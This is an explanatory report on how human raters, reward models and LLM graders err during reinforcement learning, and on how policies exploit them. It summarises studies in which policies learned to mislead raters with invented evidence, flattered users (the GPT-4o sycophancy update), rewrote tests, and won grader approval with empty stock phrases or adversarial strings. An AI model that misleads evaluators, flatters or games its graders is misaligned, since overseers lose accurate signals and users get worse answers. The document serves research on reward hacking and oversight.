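People can judge outputs that no program can check, such as explanations or advice, but they are too slow to score every output in a training run. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta in which the policy wrote roughly five million responses. Reading them at one a minute would take about 85,000 hours. Developers therefore collect a smaller number of human judgements and use them to build an automatic scorer.

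### From a judgement to a reward

| What people provide | What usually scores the policy's outputs |
|---|---|
| Comparisons or ratings of outputs | A *reward model*, trained to predict those judgements |
| Reactions from users, such as a thumbs-up | A reward model trained to predict the reactions |
| A rubric written by an expert | A model grader that applies the rubric |
| An answer key written by an expert | A program that compares answers |

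The policy trains directly against a scorer that imitates human raters, not against the raters themselves. It can exploit both the raters' mistakes and the errors the scorer makes when imitating the raters.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on comparisons. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each output a score $s$, and its training fits the scores to the raters' choices:

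$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the flattering answer 0.41 higher, because $1/(1+e^{-0.41})$ is 0.60. The raters' bias is mild, since they still choose the plainer answer 40% of the time, but the reward model scores the flattering one higher every time. The policy can therefore learn to increase its reward by flattering.

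*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training against models of those preferences sometimes made the policy less truthful.

### Mistakes that people and models share

Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human misconceptions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday events. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader is asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, but people and models often chose "warmer". People answered 71% of the questions correctly on average. The model that resembled them most, gemma-4-12b, tended to get the same kinds of question wrong (correlation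 0.89). People also tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, so carelessness doesn't explain the pattern.

Stronger models shared fewer of these errors. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and their mistakes matched people's less closely. A weak policy may therefore share more misconceptions with its raters than a strong one does, at least about everyday events.

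*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared people and GPT-5-mini on the same items, which ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. Three to five people from a pool of 420 answered each item. The model was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The human majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items.

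People were right on half of all items, but on 29% of the items the model got wrong. If their errors and the model's were independent, people would be right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of all items. The actual share is lower, partly because some of the datasets are hard for everyone. But even if errors were independent within each dataset, the published accuracies imply a share of about 12%.

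This overlap may overstate the error that a rater would share with a policy, because a rater who believes a different wrong answer will still reject the policy's answer. The participants could also use the internet and AI tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and told them not to rely on AI alone, but some of the overlap may still come from participants who consulted a model.

The main exception was detecting deception, where people's errors and the model's hardly overlapped. In transcripts where an AI tutor pursued a hidden goal, people caught social manipulation, such as attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats, such as suspicious links disguised as teaching material.

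People also differ from one another more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The formula for effective sample size used earlier for groups of outputs gives about 1.2 independent forecasters for three such models and about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

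### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence that a policy can learn to mislead raters. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it in separate runs against two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences.

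For programming, the researchers first watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

People then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without being told which model wrote them. The 35 readers were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per question. The ten programmers were students with Python experience, and had ten minutes per question and could run the code. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

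| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The policies' true accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Assuming about half the answers were correct, their $J$ fell from 0.14 to −0.17, so rewards based directly on their verdicts would have favoured wrong answers.

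Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' output. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Training on the true reward instead improved accuracy and produced a model that misled people far less often.

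### A dispute about the cause

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found that the reading task had been close to impossible. They report in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software cut each story so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer held enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two choices and the policy's argument, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the story.

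They switched to Llama 3.1 and repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story and letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again hid the story from the reward model and truncated it for the policy, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

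This undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect on the reading task. It doesn't overturn the human results, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people. They also retrained only one of the three set-ups. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

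Wen's group replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many training frameworks truncate text. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who lack time to check a long article. Withholding the story is a fair model of some human supervision, but their paper had not disclosed that they did so.

Even if the critics' interpretation is right, the experiment identifies a condition that makes persuasion likely. The policy could not find the right answer and the scorer could not recognise it, so the policy could raise its reward only by making a better argument. Small coding models similarly started rewriting their tests when honest solutions earned too little reward.

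### Difficulty and persuasion

A rater may accept a wrong answer because the question is hard to check in the time available. Wen's evaluators had three minutes for a 5,000-token story that would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Such a short time limit would lead to many mistakes whichever model wrote the answer. Raters accept even more wrong answers to the same questions when the policy has learned what convinces people.

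Wen's design separates the errors people already missed from the effect of the training, because the false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong. Before the training, people missed 41.0% of these errors (first row). The additional 24.1 points reflect what the policy learned.

Unlike difficulty, which is tied to particular problems, persuasion can be a general shortcut. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to persuade one other language model, and the trained model's gains carried over to listeners from two other model families. All the listeners were models, so the experiment doesn't show that the skill works on people.

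In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well people judge a reasoning model's answers. High-school graduates saw eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different supporting material. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

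| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% |
| Full written reasoning | 76.0% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this, since the full reasoning mostly made people accept more right answers. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. They also did not train the model on human approval, so the study did not test whether a reasoning model would learn to persuade people as Wen's policies did.

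It does show how little these raters could tell from the answer alone. Raters may not read the reasoning critically either. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's output depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed.

### Rewards from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on reactions from users rather than paid raters has already caused this sort of problem in a real product. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

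An OpenAI update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the company's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Its user trials measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences, which were much the same signal as the new reward. If users reward flattery, such a trial will make a flattering model look better. The testers' doubts were more independent evidence, and OpenAI later said it was wrong to overrule them.

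Meta's experiment measured the effect of a user reward more directly. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million examples to predict whether a user would mark a response with a heart. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy that differed only in how much weight they gave this reward.

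In a live test, the version with the highest weight on this reward received 28% more hearts than the one with none, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much weight also taught the policy to repeat closing phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they close a conversation warmly, so the reward model had learned to score goodbyes highly.

The 0.95 correlation came from models that had not trained on this reward, so it could not show how training on the reward would change a policy's behavior. Real users also gave the trained policy more hearts, so it was not only exploiting errors in the reward model. Users' reactions were a poor measure of whether the response had helped them.

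### More time, skill and voters

Giving raters more time should reduce the errors they make because the task itself is hard. Three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers for the reading task, so people can evidently answer those questions. But Wen's group did not test different time limits, and spending slightly longer on checks did not protect the programmers in their study from mistakes.

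Practice improved raters' accuracy in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individual accuracy was 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice. Taking a majority vote in the first round raised accuracy to 80.6%.

Majority voting reduces scattered mistakes but can increase errors when a wrong answer persuades most raters. If each rater independently accepts a wrong answer 41% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 37% of the time. If each rater accepts it 65% of the time, the majority accepts it 72% of the time.

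There is less evidence on experts. Xu and colleagues used lay raters, who scored 44.3% on graduate-level science questions, and warn that experts might do much better. The programmers in Wen's study had relevant training, yet nine in ten made more mistakes when judging the trained policy's code. Experts can catch errors that take specialist knowledge to spot, but they also have limited time and can look for the wrong signs.

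### Raters with an AI assistant

A model can help a rater by searching for evidence, criticising an answer or suggesting a verdict. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that was right on 87.7% of the sentences it checked. They asked people to rate the sentences it was least confident about, and showed different groups different parts of its output.

Of nine kinds of help given to raters, only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. When the assistant's verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

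One method used the model's verdict where the model was confident and the majority vote of raters shown quotations everywhere else. It was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. The quotations no longer helped once raters had more practice, and these practiced raters were less accurate when they saw the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence.

Xu and colleagues also found that people relied too heavily on a model's suggestions. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on 122 items where it had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, an increase that could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the model was wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who liked AI less were more accurate at correcting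 labels suggested by a model.

Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone. Showing raters opposing arguments may help them resist a one-sided case, but in Jain's experiment a debate between two versions of the assistant's output didn't help when the assistant was right or hurt when it was wrong.

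An assistant can also bring back the shared errors that a human rater was supposed to avoid. Suppose a rater working alone accepts 40% of the policy's wrong answers, and a rater with an assistant adopts its verdict 60% of the time and otherwise decides alone. The assisted rater then accepts a wrong answer 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time when the assistant catches the error, but 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76% of the time when the assistant misses it.

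An assistant that misses 20% of the policy's errors lowers the overall false acceptance rate to 28%. If the assistant misses more than 40%, the rater does worse than with no help. An assistant built from the same model as the policy is more likely to miss the policy's mistakes. The policy could also learn which arguments convince the assistant, and the rater would then accept many of them, which would count as human approval.

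## How often model graders share the errors of the model they grade

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model score the outputs instead. A grader that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes as the policy, the model being trained. The grader most similar to the policy is the policy itself, followed by models from the same family and then models from other companies. Few studies test a grader on the policy it trains, so most of the evidence comes from comparing models on benchmark questions.

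### The policy grades itself

A policy can supply its own reward when there is no answer key. In *majority voting*, the policy answers a problem many times, and its most common answer serves as the key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 outputs per problem, rewarded those that matched the majority answer, and trained on 32 of the 64 with GRPO.

*Confidence rewards* need no vote, because they favour outputs to which the policy gave a high probability. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several versions. One is the average log-probability of an output's tokens. If the output has $n$ tokens and the policy gave them probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$ as it wrote them, the reward is

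$$R = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

An output earns −0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9 and −0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5, whether or not the answer is right.

Either reward reinforces the policy's most common or most confident mistakes. Yet when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 questions without the answers, its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the majority labels were.

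Most rewards can be correct even when the majority label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight outputs give 5, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The majority label is 5, so the two 5s are wrongly rewarded and the 12 is wrongly denied a reward. The other five outputs correctly get no reward, so five of the eight rewards are correct. The more the wrong answers scatter, the fewer of them match the wrong label. In Zuo and colleagues' run, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's outputs. *TR-ICRL* (2026) found a similar gap between label and reward accuracy on AIME 2024, where 16.56% of majority answers and 71.71% of rewards were correct.

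Zuo and colleagues give these correct rejections much of the credit for the method's success. But the untrained policy was right in only 12.9% of its attempts, so a checker that rejected everything would have been right about 87% of the time, not far below the 92%. In the example, both rewarded outputs are wrong and the only correct one goes unrewarded, so $a$ = 2/7, $r$ = 1 and $J$ = −0.29. GRPO gives each answer of 5 an advantage of +1.73 and the answer of 12 an advantage of −0.58. Whenever the majority is wrong, no correct output can earn the reward, so the useful signal has to come from problems where the majority is right, or from habits that carry over between problems.

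He et al. found that training on majority votes for a small set of problems can avoid collapse even when every initial majority is wrong, and that wrong majorities can still improve reasoning. Some of the gain may have little to do with the votes. On MATH-500, training on majority votes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 36.7 points, but random rewards raised the same model's score by 21.4 points in *Spurious Rewards*. Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 15.1 points on MATH-500 is better evidence that the votes carry information, because Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse.

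### Longer training on the policy's own votes

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority. The sample may happen to favour an answer that the policy doesn't usually give, which drawing more outputs fixes. The policy's most common answer may also be wrong. If the policy gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, drawing more outputs makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

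*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns the reward during training, so its share of the vote grows in later rounds. Gupta and Joshi report that the majority answer in that study was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 questions and 73.33% of AIME 2024 questions.

The theory of He et al. predicts that majority votes and confidence rewards both sharpen whatever the policy initially preferred. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such reward. How soon it fell depended more on the model's initial knowledge than on engineering choices. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly step 1,000.

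In this example, training can raise the reward while making it less accurate. As the outputs concentrate on one wrong answer, more of them match the majority and earn the reward. The scattered wrong answers, which correctly earned no reward and made up most of the cases where the reward was right, disappear. If all eight outputs now say 5, all eight are wrongly rewarded.

Average accuracy can hide this damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lin and colleagues in which, across three models, majority-vote training caused models to lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gain it on only 0.7%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. The average rises from 45% to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. Models rarely gain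 the ability to solve a problem because the reward discourages a right answer until it becomes the most common one.

### Models from the same family

Using a separate model as the grader stops the policy from grading itself, but the grader may still favour outputs like its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies by Liu and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models are biased towards their own outputs. Style could explain some of this bias. Shared mistakes could also contribute, because a grader without a reference answer has to judge correctness itself. If it makes the same mistake as the policy, it will accept the policy's wrong answer.

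Goel and colleagues tested whether the bias extends to other models. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 fields, and had nine models judge the answers without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 41% against the answer key, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B.

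Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured overlap more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For pairs of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, a Llama model that reads images and the text-only Llama model it seems to derive from chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

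Models from the same company shared errors more often than models from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 points on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. These increases are small compared with how often unrelated models share errors.

### Models from other companies

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If models chose wrong options at random |
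|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On HELM, the agreement rate was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, far more than the effect of coming from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 5.0 points higher, slightly less than the company effect. Kim and colleagues also found two HELM models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though nobody has publicly stated a link between them.

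The comparison with random choice overstates how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so any two test-takers would agree more often than chance predicts. Errors in the answer key also inflate the count of shared mistakes, because two models that answer such a question correctly are both marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same "wrong" option, as they would if the answer key were wrong.

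When a grader uses its own answers as the answer key, it accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes. Suppose a policy answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the grader answers 80 correctly, including 57 of the 60 the policy got right. Both are then wrong on 17 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the grader accepts about 10 of the policy's 40 wrong answers. Together with the 57 correct answers it accepts, this gives the policy a measured score of about 67 instead of 60.

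Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a grader. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and the overstatement was sometimes largest for models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked correct answers wrong when they differed from its own.

Raw agreement between two models also rises simply because both are good. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

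$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 60% of the time on four-option questions would both be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 5.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.413. If the two models being compared have those accuracies and agree on 65% of questions, $\kappa_p$ = (0.65 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413) = 0.40. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies explain, and 1 means complete agreement.

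Goel and colleagues' nine graders gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by this measure, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble good graders. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every grader. This is the best evidence here that graders favour models similar to them, regardless of who made those models. It does not prove that similarity causes the bias, because nobody has yet made a model less similar to a grader without also changing the model's abilities.

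Similarity also limits what one model can teach another. Goel and colleagues had small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters label data for 15 language tasks, then trained larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the labels. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the small models averaged 79.2%. Gains tended to be larger when the two models were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

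On questions that a small model got right but a large model trained on true labels got wrong, large models trained on the small models' labels were correct 42.2% of the time. They had therefore learned something new from those labels. These large models were trained to imitate labels, not with reinforcement learning, but a reward can similarly teach a policy only the distinctions that the grader can make.

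### Nine graders with two effective votes

A panel of graders from many companies might cancel out any mistakes that a single grader shares with the model it grades. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of sentences, the label that 100 people had chosen most often counted as correct.

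Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation $\phi$ between the errors of every two models. The average was 0.391. The effective-sample formula that Xin used for eight outputs scored by one checker also applies to nine graders that score one item:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The nine graders thus provided about as much information as two independent ones. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would provide no more information than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones.

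All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items. The best single model was right on 71.8%, and nine independent voters with the same individual accuracies would be right on about 94%. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step first, their errors became more alike and $n_{\text{eff}}$ fell to 1.94.

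Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Correlations were about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.389 for other pairs, and Claude and Gemini had the highest, at 0.603. With the best model from each of the seven companies, $n_{\text{eff}}$ was only 1.93.

Many of these items are ambiguous, and an "error" is a departure from what most people chose, so the models may share a different reading of the sentences. But the result was almost the same on RewardBench, where graders choose between two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, yet $n_{\text{eff}}$ was 1.99. Kohli also estimates that ten people amount to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks. That comparison somewhat favours people, because their own majority defines the correct label.

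### Low overlap among frontier graders

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) seems to contradict Kohli. Graders were given a research report or the record of a coding agent's work, along with one requirement, and asked whether the output met it. Human annotators had labelled all 2,458 cases. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that strong graders are not interchangeable, and that their failures come more from each model's habits than from the difficulty of the requirement.

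The two results measure different things. Overlap usually means the number of cases that both graders get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. Peng and colleagues do not define the term, but on this reading their figures can be converted into correlations. If two graders each have an error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\phi$, both are wrong with probability $p = e^2 + \phi\,e(1-e)$, and the overlap is $p/(2e - p)$. In the table, $e$ comes from the graders' average scores. For Peng and colleagues these are balanced accuracies, which weight met and unmet requirements equally, so the last two rows are rough.

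| Study and task | Error rate | Overlap if independent | Overlap | Correlation $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 32% | 19% | 42% (calculated) | 0.39 |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | 7% | 4% | 16% | 0.22 (calculated) |
| Peng and colleagues, coding | 13% | 7% | 21% | 0.24 (calculated) |

Both findings can therefore be true. An overlap of 16% is about four times what independent graders with so few errors would show. Overlap also shrinks as graders improve, even if the correlation stays the same. The frontier graders' errors seem less alike than those of Kohli's models, because at Kohli's correlation they would have overlapped by 28% on research reports and 31% on coding. The same formula gives about two effective votes for the three graders and about three for nine such graders.

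If Peng and colleagues instead meant the share of one grader's errors that another also makes, the correlation would be only about 0.09, which is still above chance. Three graders' votes would then be equivalent to about 2.5 independent votes.

The correlation may be lower because the models are newer, or because checking a stated requirement depends less on assumptions that models share than interpreting an ambiguous sentence does. The graders also erred in different directions. On coding, GPT-5.4 often rejected work for lacking things that were not required, while the other two tended to overlook missing steps. One grader's wrongful rejection and another's wrongful acceptance can't occur on the same case, so this difference lowers the overlap. But only wrongful acceptances let a policy's mistakes through, and two lenient graders may share many more of those than the average suggests.

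Neither study included a policy that was being trained. The table gives a rough idea of how often a grader would share a policy's errors if the policy resembled the graders as much as they resemble one another. When one of Kohli's models is wrong on an item, another is also wrong about 59% of the time. For Peng and colleagues' graders, the figure is 28% on research reports and 34% on coding.

### When the policy gets stronger

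These figures describe fixed models, but a policy changes during training. Gupta and Joshi report on a study by Zhou and colleagues in which graders saw no reference answer. As the models that wrote the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the grader rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so the false acceptance rate $a$ rose from 32% to 83%. At that rate, a grader that also rejected more than 17% of correct answers would have a negative $J$.

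This can happen even if the grader gets no worse. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong answers to easy problems and 15% of wrong answers to hard ones. If a weak model makes 70% of its mistakes on easy problems, the grader catches about 68% of the model's mistakes. If a strong model makes only 3% of its mistakes on easy problems, the grader catches about 17%. The strong model makes fewer mistakes overall, but most are on hard problems, where the grader is also weak. This is the covariance described at the start. Stronger models may also write more convincing wrong answers, and we can't distinguish these causes from the two rates alone.

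In the same study, the grader also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A capable policy has the most to learn from the hardest problems, but the grader would often give its correct answers to them no reward. Zhou and colleagues compared different models outside reinforcement learning, so researchers still need to measure how quickly a grader becomes less reliable on a single policy as that policy improves.

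Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a grader is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistically correcting its scores can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

Developers could replace the grader with a stronger one as the policy improves, but the stronger grader may share more of the policy's remaining errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

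A more accurate grader can miss fewer of the policy's errors in total even when its errors correlate more with the policy's. If a grader is wrong on 30% of items and its errors correlate with the policy's at 0.2, it is wrong on 44% of the items that an equally accurate policy gets wrong. If both error rates fall to 10% and the correlation doubles to 0.4, that figure is 46%, so the grader catches about the same share of the policy's errors. But the items that both get wrong fall from 13% of all items to under 5%.

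## What happens when a model is trained against a model grader

When a model grader supplies the reward, the policy can repeat mistakes that the grader shares, and it can also learn which outputs the grader wrongly accepts. Researchers have studied this mainly with two kinds of grader.

A *reference-based grader* reads the question, the policy's output and a stored answer, then replies yes or no, as the model checkers for answer matching do. A *rubric grader* is for tasks with no single right answer, such as medical advice. It reads a list of criteria and decides whether the output meets each one. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the grader considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

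$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an output meets only the first and third. Its reward should be 0.7, but it will be 1 if the grader wrongly credits the second. A policy can therefore gain reward from many small mistakes by a rubric grader, while a single mistake by a reference-based grader can give it the full reward.

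### Answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed even though the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answers. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens that introduced a solution without giving one. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of outputs became the same stock opening phrase, which the grader kept rewarding.

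The group then gave a range of graders ten answers with no content, either stock openers or little more than punctuation. On MATH, the set of competition problems that MATH-500 is drawn from, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them as correct 78.7% of the time on average. If it scored real attempts correctly, a policy that solved fewer than 78.7% of the problems would get more reward from giving these empty answers than from trying to solve the problems.

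Li, Wu and Liu (2025) measured how often such collapses happen in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 500 MATH problems with Qwen3-30B as the grader, in ten runs with different random seeds. They counted a run as collapsed if the grader wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 outputs. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on the easier GSM8K problems. Across both sets, 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

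A stronger policy exploited the same grader less. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the grader wrongly accepted 96, 164 and 191 outputs. This fits the calculation above, because a policy that solves more problems gains less from an empty answer.

### Retraining the grader on its failures

Li and colleagues also tested a defence during training. They searched for short, ordinary-looking strings that made graders change a correct "no" to "yes", then fine-tuned a Qwen3-30B grader to reject them. None of the 20 runs with the retrained grader collapsed. On MATH, the average number of wrongly accepted outputs fell from 655 to 42. A few very bad runs inflate the 655 average, but Gupta and Joshi report that the median also fell, from 168 to 40. The policy's accuracy, measured only roughly, was 19.0% with the retrained grader and 15.4% with the original.

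The retrained grader also rejected nearly all empty outputs, an exploit the policy had found on its own. In two of the ten MATH runs, however, outputs still shrank to fewer than 30 words. The policy also had only 0.5 billion parameters, which makes it a weak test of the defence. Gupta and Joshi report that a new search still found strings that retrained graders falsely accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

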